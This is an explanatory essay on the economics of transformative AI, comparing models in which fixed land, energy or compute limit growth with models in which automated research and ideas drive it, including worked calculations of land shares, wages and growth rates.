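# Resource Competition or Abundance of Ideas in an AI-Driven Economy

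## Rival and non-rival goods, and the two predictions

Every economy produces things by combining labour, machines, land, energy and raw materials, using knowledge of how to combine them. The input that is hardest to increase tends to limit output, and its owners tend to do well. That input has changed at least once. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a long age in which land was the bottleneck. Technology barely improved, and population grew until the land could feed no more people. After the Industrial Revolution, machines and factories multiplied faster than people did, so labour became the scarce input. Wages rose, and living standards in advanced economies grew about twentyfold.

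Labour may stop being the main limit on output as AI and robots improve. If machines can do most work, including building more machines, the supply of workers grows as fast as factories can produce them. Economists disagree about what would limit output then. Some expect it to be land, energy and minerals, while others expect new ideas to keep loosening every such limit. The answer affects what states might fight over, how powers equipped with AI bargain with one another, and who gets the income.

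### Rival, non-rival and excludable goods

A good is rival if one person's use of it takes it away from others. A litre of petrol is rival because once one car burns it, no other car can. A good is non-rival if any number of people can use it at once without using it up, as with a bread recipe. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it by law, secrecy or force. For example, a film is excludable when it is only available by subscription.

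Rivalry and excludability vary separately. The economist Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize for this work, set out both properties in his paper on growth, *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). Program code is non-rival, but copyright or encryption can make it excludable. A parking space at a shopping centre is rival, but guarding it would cost more than it is worth, so in practice nobody is excluded. Rivalry is a property of the good itself, so no law can make one litre of petrol run two cars. Excludability depends partly on the legal system, and a legislature can change who may use a design.

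Human skill is also a rival good, though this is less obvious. Romer's example is the ability to add. Someone who can add cannot be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. Copying a written design, however, costs almost nothing compared with creating it.

### The replication argument

A manufacturer that wants to double its output can build a second, identical factory, hire an identical workforce and buy the same materials again. It does not have to invent the product again, because both factories can use the same design at the same time.

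Romer illustrated this with disk drives. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. Doubling the rival inputs, by adding a second factory and another 100 workers, doubles output to 200,000 drives. If the engineers had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make, doubling everything, including design effort, would have tripled the total storage capacity produced.

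Ideas can raise income per person, not just total income, because one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, contrasts a computer with the code for the first spreadsheet. One more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code can make any number of workers more productive. The stock of ideas doesn't have to be divided among people, as farmland does.

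The argument has less bearing on natural resources than it may seem to, because it assumes that *every* rival input doubles, and nobody can double the land on a planet of fixed size. Romer knew this, and wrote that it doesn't affect the argument, which concerns what would happen if every rival input did double. Jones also counts inputs in finite supply as rival. So if factories and workers double while land and ore do not, output less than doubles (provided land and ore matter to production at all), and better designs have to make up the shortfall. The two predictions differ mainly on how much of that shortfall better designs can make up.

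Ideas also raise the question of how their designers get paid. Under full competition, each rival input earns its marginal product, which is the output added by its last unit. Those payments use up all the revenue and leave nothing for the designer. Vollrath, in *What Assumptions Matter for Growth Theory?*, reduces the problem to three statements: doubling the rival inputs doubles output, the owners of ideas receive some income, and rival inputs earn their full marginal product. Any two can be true together, but not all three. Since firms do earn money from designs, the third must be dropped. Designers earn their income by using patents, secrecy or copy protection to exclude people, and then charging more than production costs, so an idea can be expensive to use even when it costs nothing to reuse.

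### Shares, rents and substitution

A *factor share* is the fraction of total income that goes to the owners of one input, such as labour, capital (machines, buildings and equipment) or land. According to Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, capital's share in the developed world has ranged from 20 to 40 percent, and the share going to natural resources worldwide is now around 5 percent.

A *fixed factor* is an input whose supply investment cannot increase. "Land" is the usual short name, and it takes in natural resources generally. The income from owning such a thing is *rent*. When a city grows around a field, the field earns more every year although its owner does nothing, and no rival can manufacture another field in the same spot. (What a tenant pays for a flat is only partly rent in this sense, since some of it pays for the building.)

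A *quasi-rent* looks like a rent, but it comes from a temporary shortage and disappears once supply catches up. If demand for a chip exceeds what factories can make, whoever already has the chips earns unusually high profits until new factories open. Either kind of income can accompany a high price, so telling them apart requires checking whether supply grows when people try to expand it.

The last term, the *elasticity of substitution*, matters most. It measures how easily one input replaces another, as the percentage by which buyers increase their relative use of an input when its relative price falls by 1 percent. It is zero for left and right shoes, because nobody buys extra left shoes however cheap they become. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input holds output back, and an input that becomes plentiful loses so much of its price that its owners' share of income shrinks. When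 it is above 1, the scarcer input does not hold output back, and the owners of the plentiful input gain share.

Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give historical examples of both sides. Food is hard to replace with other goods, so people spent a larger share of their income on it when it was scarcer. Factory goods easily replaced handmade ones, and people spent a larger share of their income on them as they became more abundant. Trammell also gives his own example of a desert in which a few people own all the oases. If every owner digs new wells until the desert becomes a swamp, the owners have far more water to sell but earn less from it in total. The first prediction relies on the same mechanism, with machines in place of water and land in place of whatever is still scarce in the desert.

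### The two predictions

The resource prediction starts from *full automation*, the condition in which machines can do every productive task, including building more machines. Factories can then reproduce robots, chips and the labour they supply, so competition pushes their prices towards the cost of making another one. Land, raw materials and perhaps energy cannot be reproduced in this way. Korinek therefore expects that computers, robots and human labour may get cheaper relative to energy, food and housing. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources, however much on-screen entertainment it supplies. Income then moves to the owners of whatever cannot be reproduced. The prediction requires only that machines multiply faster than resources and are a poor replacement for them, not that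 any resource runs out.

The ideas prediction starts from the replication argument and from a long record of failed warnings. In an essay for Econlib, an online economics library, Romer compared production to cooking. If growth meant only more of the same cooking, the world would run out of ingredients, but growth has come from better recipes that get more value from each unit of raw material. A century before his 1990 paper, the only visual use for iron oxide was as a pigment, but by 1990 manufacturers were putting it on plastic tape and selling video recordings. Most recipes are more modest, such as the change in the shape of coffee cups, described in Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, that let shops stock one type of lid. Romer argues that every generation has seen the limits and underestimated how many ideas were left to find. The prediction is that automated research will speed up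 the search for recipes, so that a substitute or a process that uses less material arrives before any shortage can hold back output for long.

In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which shares its title with his article, Korinek points out that economists call a resource scarce whenever its price is above zero, so he prefers "material abundance" to "post-scarcity". A sensible reading of the ideas prediction is that copper can still have a price but won't be what stops growth.

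Some present-day facts favour the ideas side. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later review with the same title as their guide, note that the natural resource share is below 5 percent and not appreciably rising. People consume energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Rare-earth metals occur in low concentrations throughout the crust, so getting more of them mainly requires energy to mine and refine them. But the low resource share comes from a period in which labour was the bottleneck, so we can't infer from it what will happen to resource owners once labour stops being one.

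### Why the predictions are not opposites

AI involves both rival and non-rival goods. Trammell and Korinek call the output of a model query a "non-rival packet of information", and a theorem or drug design produced in a data centre is available to everyone whom its owner does not exclude. The chip-hours and electricity used to produce it are as rival as petrol. A trained model is an odd hybrid in Romer's terms. Like a design, it can be copied at almost no cost, but every running copy occupies hardware, much as a skill is tied to a person's body.

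Trammell and Korinek estimate the size of that constraint. They calculate that if software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' total computing capacity had been doubling about every ten months for six years. The supply of ideas therefore depends on physical equipment that someone has to build and power, while better ideas about chips and power plants let the same equipment do more.

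The two predictions also answer partly different questions, one about who gets paid and the other about how much there is. An invented example shows how far apart these can come. Let total income grow from 100 to 10,000 while the share of landowners rises from 5 to 95 percent. Landowners go from 5 to 9,500. Everyone else goes from 95 to 500. About 96 percent of the extra income has gone to landowners, and everyone else is still more than five times richer. So the ideas camp would be right that resources did not stop growth, and the resource camp right about where the money went. (The fivefold gain would feel smaller to people who spend most of their income on housing and food, if those are what rose in price.)

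Abundance can be unevenly distributed even without land. In Restrepo's (2025) model, machines become able to do all economically valuable work, output grows along with the supply of computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero as income goes to the owners of computers instead. Because ideas are excludable, an economy could also have many useful designs while most of its income goes to the few firms that hold the rights to them.

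### Three time horizons

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people having different dates in mind, and it helps to keep three periods apart.

*Today's build-out* runs to about 2030. Companies are adding data centres and power supply, people still do most physical work, and many high incomes may be quasi-rents. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model this period in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Capital adjusts slowly in their model, so its owners keep some of the early gains that would go to wages in the long run. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and labour's share of US income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Even then, faster research adds well under one percent to labour productivity, because physical tasks still hold research back. Such tasks are *weak links*, which limit total output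 because production needs them and they improve slowly. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

Korinek suggests measuring the speed of *rapid industrial growth* by how long robots and server farms together would take to double themselves. This *doubling time* depends on how much a machine produces, how much of that output its owners reinvest and how quickly machines wear out. In an example from Coefficient Giving's *Catchup Growth Technical Note*, two dollars' worth of machines yields one dollar of output a year. If, for illustration, owners reinvest half of that output and 5 percent of machines wear out annually, the stock grows by 20 percent a year and doubles in a little under four years. The *Catchup Growth Technical Note* adds that land, energy or materials must not limit growth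 first, and the resource prediction depends on this condition.

*An economy near physical limits* has little room left to grow. Growth at a constant percentage rate cannot go on forever in a finite world, and the 2020 guide by Trammell and Korinek treats explosive growth as something that could last only until land, energy or another limit stops it. Trammell expects the natural resource share to reach 100 percent as the world fills up with solar panels and robot factories, but thinks it may stay low for a long time before then. The two predictions are compatible if the one about ideas applies to this middle period and the one about resources applies to the end. The remaining dispute is over how long the middle period lasts and how much of its income goes to landowners.

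## Growth models in which land or energy is fixed

Economists who model the resource prediction usually divide an economy's inputs into land and everything else. They assume that machines greatly increase the supply of everything else, then work out what happens to output, rents and wages. Energy counts as land only once its supply has stopped growing, and for now people can still build more power stations.

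### How scarcity moves from labour to land

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, modelled machines that can do any job a person can do. Total labour in their model is the number of workers plus the number of machine equivalents, which is combined with ordinary capital such as buildings and tools. In the short run, an extra machine worker makes labour more plentiful relative to capital. The machine earns what it adds to output, and some income also moves from existing workers to the owners of capital, who gain exactly as much as the workers lose.

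This loss need not last. Investors respond to the higher return by adding buildings and tools, and if they can also build machine workers cheaply enough, the two grow at the same rate. The economy then grows exponentially by accumulating both, without new technology. Each worker, human or machine, has as much capital to work with as before, so in the simplest case wages return to their original level, though human workers receive a shrinking share of income.

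Land changes this outcome because investors can add robots but not land. The fixed input eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and the owners of the fixed input collect the rents, a result Korinek and Stiglitz call a "return of scarcity". Workers can lose even if production needs no land, because they need somewhere to live. If rich landowners take the homes near a city centre, workers on unchanged wages move to the outskirts and spend more time commuting.

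### Land's share of income

How much landowners gain depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else. The usual formula assumes that σ stays constant however large the economy gets. Let W be the amount of land and X the amount of everything else, in units that make both equal to 1 at the start, and let s be land's initial share of income. Output, also starting at 1, is then

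Y = [(1 − s)·X^ρ + s·W^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Under competition, a unit of land earns the output that one more unit would add, which works out at s·(Y/W)^(1/σ). Multiplying by W gives landowners' income, and dividing by Y gives their share. Since W stays at 1,

land's share = s / [(1 − s)·X^ρ + s].

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks towards zero as X grows, and land's share approaches 100 percent. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so X^ρ grows without limit and land's share approaches zero. When σ equals 1, the production formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = X^(1−s)·W^s, and land's share stays at s.

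Suppose land starts with 5 percent of income, roughly the current worldwide share for natural resources, and all other inputs grow 100-fold. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and output is 1/(0.95/100 + 0.05), or about 17 times its starting level. Adding more machines shrinks the first term in the bracket towards zero, so output can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20 times its starting level. The table compares this case with two others, starting from a total income of 100 (figures are rounded).

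| | Total income | Landowners' income | Everyone else's income | Land's share | Pay per unit of the other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 5 | 95 | 5% | 100 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1,681 | 1,412 | 268 | 84% | 3 |
| σ = 1 | 7,943 | 397 | 7,546 | 5% | 79 |
| σ = 2 | 9,120 | 48 | 9,072 | 0.5% | 96 |

Landowners' absolute income rises about 280-fold, 79-fold and nearly tenfold in the three cases. It rises even when their share falls by nine-tenths, so a falling land share does not mean that landowners are losing money.

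The last column matters most for workers. Everyone else's total income rises in every case, but it is divided among 100 times as many inputs, so each unit earns less. A person whose work a robot can do equally well earns what the robot earns. With technology unchanged, that person's wage falls by 97 percent when σ is 0.5, by 21 percent when it is 1, and by about 4 percent when it is 2.

### Growth on a fixed amount of land

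Trammell and Korinek revised their review in 2025, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published it in 2026. They think a hard resource limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future, but consider it optimistic to assume that resources will not slow growth at all. They therefore work with σ = 1, the middle case. Let α be the exponent on capital, which after full automation covers nearly everything except land, and let A be the level of technology:

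Y = A·K^α·W^(1−α).

With land constant, output grows at the rate of technological progress plus α times the growth rate of capital. If owners reinvest a constant fraction of output, capital and output end up growing at the same rate. (If capital grew faster, there would be less output per machine, and so less new investment per machine, which would slow capital down again.) The steady-state growth rate must therefore satisfy g_Y = g_A + α·g_Y, which gives

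g_Y = g_A / (1 − α).

Before full automation, labour limits accumulation in the way land does afterwards. Capital earns about a third of income, so α is about 0.33, and technological progress of 1 percent a year produces growth of about 1.5 percent, leaving population growth aside. After full automation α rises to 0.95, and the same 1 percent produces growth of 20 percent a year. Growth is about 13 times faster although land is as scarce as before. (One sentence in the 2025 text swaps the land and capital shares, but the equation puts land at 1 − α.)

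This result depends heavily on land's share. With a land share of 10 percent, the same technological progress produces growth of 10 percent a year. Growth also requires technology to keep improving. If A stops rising, investors add machines only until another one no longer pays for itself, and growth stops. Without the land constraint, accumulating machines would be enough to keep the economy growing.

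With σ below 1, the growth formula no longer applies. According to Korinek and Stiglitz, as land's share rises, inventors have more reason to raise the productivity of land and less reason to improve anything else. In the long run, all technological progress raises land productivity, and this progress sets the growth rate. In the example with σ = 0.5, doubling the productivity of each hectare raises the output ceiling from 20 to 40 times the starting level.

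*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, models an economy with three inputs: labour with an exponent of 0.25, ordinary capital with 0.5, and computers with 0.02. Population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. In the model, the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year while machines are too expensive to replace people. Once they are cheap enough, growth rises to 45 percent a year, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

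Hanson does not mention land as a fixed input, but the three exponents in his model add up to only 0.77, so doubling all the inputs less than doubles output. Trammell and Korinek's earlier guide presents a simplified version with land as the missing input. On this reading, Hanson's numbers give land an exponent of 0.23, far above 5 percent. Growth still rises tenfold because the model assumes that computers keep getting cheaper so quickly. Hanson also cited a projection from past growth trends that gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one to two years. This had not happened by late 2026.

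### Wages when land is scarce

Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If newcomers have the same skills as the existing population, and investors build enough tools and buildings for everyone, wages stay the same. If the newcomers' skills differ, the existing workforce gains overall from trading with them, although people in some occupations may lose. Both results assume that everything the newcomers need can expand along with their numbers, which is not true on an island with a fixed amount of farmland, where more workers means less land for each.

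With σ = 1, the effect on wages depends on which inputs technology improves. If progress raises the productivity of all inputs equally, investors keep adding machines until the return falls to the lowest level that savers will accept. A person who is interchangeable with a machine earns the same as the machine, so the wage stays flat while output grows. If progress improves machines but not people, the wage falls. The earlier guide includes a version in which technology improves both robots and equipment, and the wage falls towards zero. When only equipment improves, the wage levels off.

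In Hanson's model, employers pay a person no more than the cost of using an equivalent machine. Interest rates are steady, so wages fall with computer prices, by about 29 percent a year. Hanson noted that wages could fall below what a person needs to live on if machines need less. But if customers want some services only from humans, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, wages rise with output and the economy takes 27 months to double instead of 18.

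Most of these results assume that machines can replace people perfectly, but Trammell and Korinek also work out what happens when they cannot. If all progress goes into machines, wages rise as long as α is greater than ρ, where ρ now describes substitution between machines and people. With a land share of 5 percent, wages rise whenever the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 20. An elasticity of 20 is very high, so a small land share reduces wages only when machines are almost perfect substitutes for people. If land is hard to replace, though, its share keeps growing and α keeps falling, so wages eventually fall even if machines are only fairly good substitutes.

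A fixed input can also lower wages before machines can do everything. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task people can do.) Without a fixed input, output and wages rise forever, at about the pace of the past century. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals with a 10 percent share and hold the general level of technology constant, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25.

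The fixed supply of land or energy limits how many machines are worth building. In the first scenario, wages rise because capital accumulates faster than automation spreads, which makes the tasks left to people more valuable. Once the stock of machines stops growing, automation catches up, and people end up earning the same as machines. Workers still keep a constant share of income in the end, because the numbers of workers and machines are no longer growing.

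### Humans and machines competing for one resource

In all these models, machines are property and their income goes to whoever owns them. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, drops that assumption. Humans and machines both supply labour, use resources to maintain and reproduce themselves, and depend on one resource in fixed supply. Each has a subsistence level of output per unit of labour, above which its population grows and below which it shrinks. Thomas Malthus applied the same reasoning to human populations in 1798.

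A machine is worth having if it adds more to output than it costs to maintain. If humans own everything, including the machines and the fixed resource, the machines receive only their upkeep, while humans receive their own wages plus all the rent. Machines worth having then let the same land support more people. If machines own everything, they receive the rent and humans receive only their subsistence. Korinek points out that such an economy can work without any humans, because machines can buy what other machines produce.

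Korinek shows that as machine productivity keeps rising, human wages and the human population fall towards zero, with three exceptions. Humans survive if machines never acquire property rights, if machines have no use for the fixed resources that go into human goods, or if machines need something that requires human labour.

People could be priced out of food even if land doesn't run out, because another user can pay more for the land. In an invented example, five people live on the food from one hectare, which a farmer rents for $5,000 a year. A solar farm that powers machines could pay $50,000, so the landowner leases the hectare to the solar farm. Food prices would then have to rise steeply before a farmer could outbid the solar farm. The five people may be as productive as ever, but their wages no longer buy enough food.

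Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to benefit at first from trading with machines, which would mostly need inputs that people hardly use, such as silicon. Once there were many more machines, they would compete with people for land and energy. The human population might then shrink without famine, if people decided that they could not afford to give children enough space and education. One remedy would be to let people keep some land and energy but forbid them to sell it, creating a kind of human "reservation". Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that this works only if much more intelligent machines respect property rights. They also say that the shortage might never occur, because AI might overcome each resource limit in turn.

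Falling wages and falling living standards are separate predictions. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that wages could collapse even though two centuries of automation raised them on average. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accept that full automation will cause wages to collapse but expect most people to be much better off, because people also have income from investments. The three run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a commercial interest in this view. Hanson similarly argued in 2001 that human incomes can rise quickly while wages fall if humans keep a constant fraction of capital. Such income growth helps only those who own some capital or receive income from those who do.

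### Compute as the scarce input

In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), the scarce input is compute, the processing power of all the economy's computers. Unlike land, compute can grow without limit in this model. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing food or energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work does not have to expand, and Restrepo's examples include hospitality, crafts and possibly academic economics.

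Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. From then on, output is proportional to the total supply of compute, counting human work as the compute it saves. If replacing a translator would take $30,000 worth of compute a year, an employer will pay the translator up to that amount, because hiring the translator frees the compute for other uses. Wages therefore settle at the cost of the compute that would replace the worker. People whose supplementary work is not automated earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, since otherwise automating their jobs would be profitable too.

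Labour's share falls towards zero because compute keeps growing while the amount of human work does not. Restrepo puts the capacity of a human brain at between 10^15 and 10^18 operations per second and that of all the world's computers at about 10^21, so eight billion brains have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of today's computers. If computing capacity doubled every ten months, as the stock of Nvidia chips recently has, computers would need about 11 to 19 years to catch up. Even then, labour's share could be as high as half. Restrepo cites a long-run estimate of 10^54 operations per second, at which point human work would be a negligible part of the total.

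In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines moving a small group of workers to a zone without AGI, where they would produce exactly as people did before and earn at least their old wages. An efficient economy has no reason to set up such a zone, so workers must already earn at least as much outside it.

Restrepo's proof assumes that the zone needs only people. If it also needs land or energy, it has to compete with the AGI economy for them, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument then no longer holds. The disagreement with Korinek and Stiglitz over wages is largely about this assumption. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents together would still rise. But that sum can rise while people who own no land become poorer.

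Compute also differs from land in how its returns change over time. Korinek and Suh expect its owners to earn very high returns at first, and ordinary returns once enough chips exist. The early profits would be quasi-rents. If something limits chip production or power supply, its owners would earn the lasting rents.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, objects that physical work may resist automation. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, can take far more computation than tasks people find hard, such as mathematics. In Bara's example, physical and mental work each account for half of output. Machines take over the mental work after about 12 years, and labour's share falls from 100 to 50 percent. It stays near 50 percent until machines can also do the physical work, after about 92 years, and then falls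 to zero.

These dates deserve little weight. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10^22 operations per second but enters that figure into the example as operations per year, making it about 30 million times too small. The example also has a workforce of only about 500,000 people, an error in the opposite direction. In Restrepo's model, each task requires its own amount of compute to automate, though Bara says the model assumes the same amount for all tasks. The two models differ because Bara lets some essential physical tasks require infinite compute. Labour then keeps a positive share forever, as it also can if compute stops growing. If every task requires finite compute and the supply of compute is unlimited, Restrepo's result still holds but arrives later.

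*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises another objection. It argues that unchecked AI work can appear valuable while damaging the economy, so people will still be needed to choose goals, verify results and accept liability. Human checking would then be the scarce input, and much of the income might go to those who do it. The argument depends on machines never becoming reliable enough to check one another.

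### How much depends on the elasticity

The models assume a value for σ without establishing what it is, and small differences in that value greatly change how far output can grow. With land at 5 percent of income and σ below 1, output can grow to at most (1/0.05)^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level. For σ = 0.2, output can only about double. For σ = 0.5, the limit is the 20-fold increase in the table, roughly as much as living standards in advanced economies have risen since the Industrial Revolution. For σ = 0.8, it is 160,000-fold. Land is fixed and hard to replace in all three cases, but in the last one the limit would hardly matter for a very long time.

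We can learn little from ordinary growth about which case applies. If everything except land doubles, output rises 1.90-fold with σ = 0.5, 1.93-fold with σ = 1 and 1.94-fold with σ = 2, differences too small to detect reliably in any national accounts. If everything except land instead increases 10,000-fold, output rises 20-fold with σ = 0.5, about 6,300-fold with σ = 1 and about 9,000-fold with σ = 2.

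Income shares are more informative, since the same doubling moves land's share to 9.5 percent with σ = 0.5 and to 3.6 percent with σ = 2. But a low or falling share may mean either that land is easy to replace, or that it is hard to replace but fertiliser, taller buildings and better mining have made each hectare more productive. In the second case, land's share could rise again if the number of machines grew faster than these improvements arrived.

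σ also doesn't have to stay constant. Builders can replace land with height quite easily at first, but this gets harder as towers get taller. An estimate of σ made today may therefore not apply to an economy with 100 times as many machines per hectare. A single σ for "land" also averages over differences between resources. For example, copper may have good substitutes in wiring while energy has none.

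Korinek and Suh also model automated research in a version without a fixed input. In that version, better technology raises output explosively, and wages rise with it even after machines can do every task. They expect that fixed inputs will eventually limit both research and production, but they leave a model that combines automated research with fixed inputs to later work.

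## Growth models in which ideas drive output

Better technology can make up for scarce land by getting more out of each hectare, but someone has to keep inventing it. Economists usually study this with *semi-endogenous* growth models, in which research improves technology, and technology keeps growing at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing too.

### From research to growth

Trammell and Korinek write the relationship as

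g_A ∝ A^(−β)·L^λ.

Here A is the level of technology, g_A is its growth rate, and L is the workforce, a constant fraction of which does research. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 when they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results.

Suppose that λ is 1 and β is 3. Each doubling of technology then cuts its growth rate to an eighth if the number of researchers stays the same, so keeping growth steady takes eight times as many researchers. In the long run, technology therefore grows a third as fast as the number of researchers, or λ/β times as fast in general. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology continues to improve, but more and more slowly.

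Automated research changes this because investors can build more researchers. Research effort then depends on capital, which grows with output, and output grows with technology. As long as production still needs people, output is roughly proportional to A·L, so

g_A ∝ A^(−β)·(A·L)^λ = A^(λ−β)·L^λ.

Growth accelerates without limit, even with a constant population, if λ is greater than β. In the example, λ is less than β. A doubling of technology now pays for twice as many machine researchers, but keeping the growth rate constant would take eight times as many. The growth rate therefore still falls, but to a quarter of its previous level instead of an eighth.

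Trammell and Korinek use an economy-wide estimate of λ/β of about 1/3, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that ratio, automating research alone would raise long-run technological growth only from a third to a half of the rate of population growth. The true ratio may be higher, because average ability fell as more people became researchers, whereas a data centre can run any number of copies of the best model. Correcting for this gives a ratio of about 3/5. Automating research would then raise growth to one and a half times the rate of population growth, but the ratio is still too low for endless acceleration.

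The estimated ratio of λ to β is about 5 in semiconductors, where chip efficiency has doubled roughly every 18 months while the research workforce has grown only a fifth as fast. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, doubling technology doubles the number of machine researchers but makes ideas only 15 percent harder to find. The growth rate therefore rises by about 74 percent, and the next doubling comes sooner. In software the ratio is above 1, because the computation needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly. More efficient software lets the same chips run more virtual researchers, so their number could grow explosively without new hardware.

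These two estimates may not carry over to the rest of the economy. The semiconductor estimate leaves out any ideas that chip makers took from other industries, and it implies explosive growth only if chips are all that research needs. Researchers also learn from what happens in factories, hospitals and farms, and that information accumulates only as fast as the economy produces it. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If such delays are severe enough, adding machine researchers pushes growth towards a maximum rate instead of accelerating it forever.

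The condition is much easier to meet once machines do production as well. In the previous section's model with fixed land and σ = 1, capital has an exponent α of 0.95 and eventually grows in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)), or A^20. Growth then accelerates if λ/(1 − α) is greater than β, which means that land's share of income, 1 − α, is less than λ/β. Land's share in this model is 5 percent, far below even the economy-wide estimate of 1/3 for λ/β.

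If land is hard to replace, though, its share rises as machines multiply, and on that estimate the acceleration ends when the share reaches about a third. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, this happens once all other inputs have grown 9.5-fold and output has grown nearly sevenfold. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect full automation in the near future to bring a substantial period of accelerating growth, even if resources later slow it.

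### Weak links

In the models above, machines can do all the research, and in the last one they can also do all the production. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the long period in which machines can do many tasks but not all. Output in this model requires many tasks, each done by people or by machines. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so the tasks left to people are weak links that limit output.

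Their main example is software, which makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. Let s be software's share, let X be the amount of software relative to today, and hold everything else constant. With σ = 0.5,

GDP relative to today = 1 / (s/X + 1 − s).

Ten times as much software gives 1/(0.002 + 0.98), a gain of 1.8 percent. An unlimited amount removes the first term and leaves 1/(1 − s), or 1/0.98, which would make people 2 percent richer.

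The same formula gives the previous section's 20-fold limit on output when everything except land is unlimited, since 1/(1 − 0.95) is 20. The version for other values of σ also applies here and is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table gives GDP as a multiple of today's level.

| What becomes unlimited | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
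| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except land | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Most of these estimates fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and they treat them as an upper limit on substitution between tasks. They also point to computers, whose share of US business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent while computing power became vastly more plentiful, as one would expect if σ is below 1. Neither piece of evidence concerns land or energy, for which σ could be higher or lower.

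Here too, small changes in the assumptions greatly affect the result. Conversable Economist reports a calculation from Jones's published article in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, counted as half of all inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. The formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2, but if σ is 0.5, GDP doubles.

The software example is also narrow, because its 2 percent covers only what software does today. An AI system that writes code good enough to run a construction robot takes over tasks now in the other 98 percent, which raises s. How fast growth accelerates depends mostly on how quickly s rises.

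### How quickly growth accelerates

To estimate the pace of automation from history, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's research tool list the essential tasks in several US industries and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. From this they calculate that machines in US private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. They also calculate that at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after that year. The 3.6-point minimum depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgments, and drops to 0.1 if the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported.

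They then simulate an economy in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In the March 2026 version, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential task always requires people. In a lecture that May, Jones presented slightly faster paths, with growth reaching 3.0 percent on the slow path and 13 percent by about 2040 on the fast one.

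On the slow path, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 percent of tasks forever. After that, growth explodes under full automation, but if people keep those tasks, it falls back to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people get better at them.

In an intermediate case, people always do some of the work, but their share shrinks toward zero. The long-run growth rate is then Φ·n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly each round of ideas feeds the next. Jones and Tonetti's slow path has a Φ of 0.95, which gives growth of 19 percent a year if the population grows 1 percent a year, though the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9 percent, and at 1 or above the growth rate has no upper limit. The model is therefore much more informative about the next few decades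 than about where growth ends up.

Income becomes infinite because the model includes labour and capital but no land or energy, so nothing limits output once machines take over the last human task. In a real economy, some physical input would then limit output.

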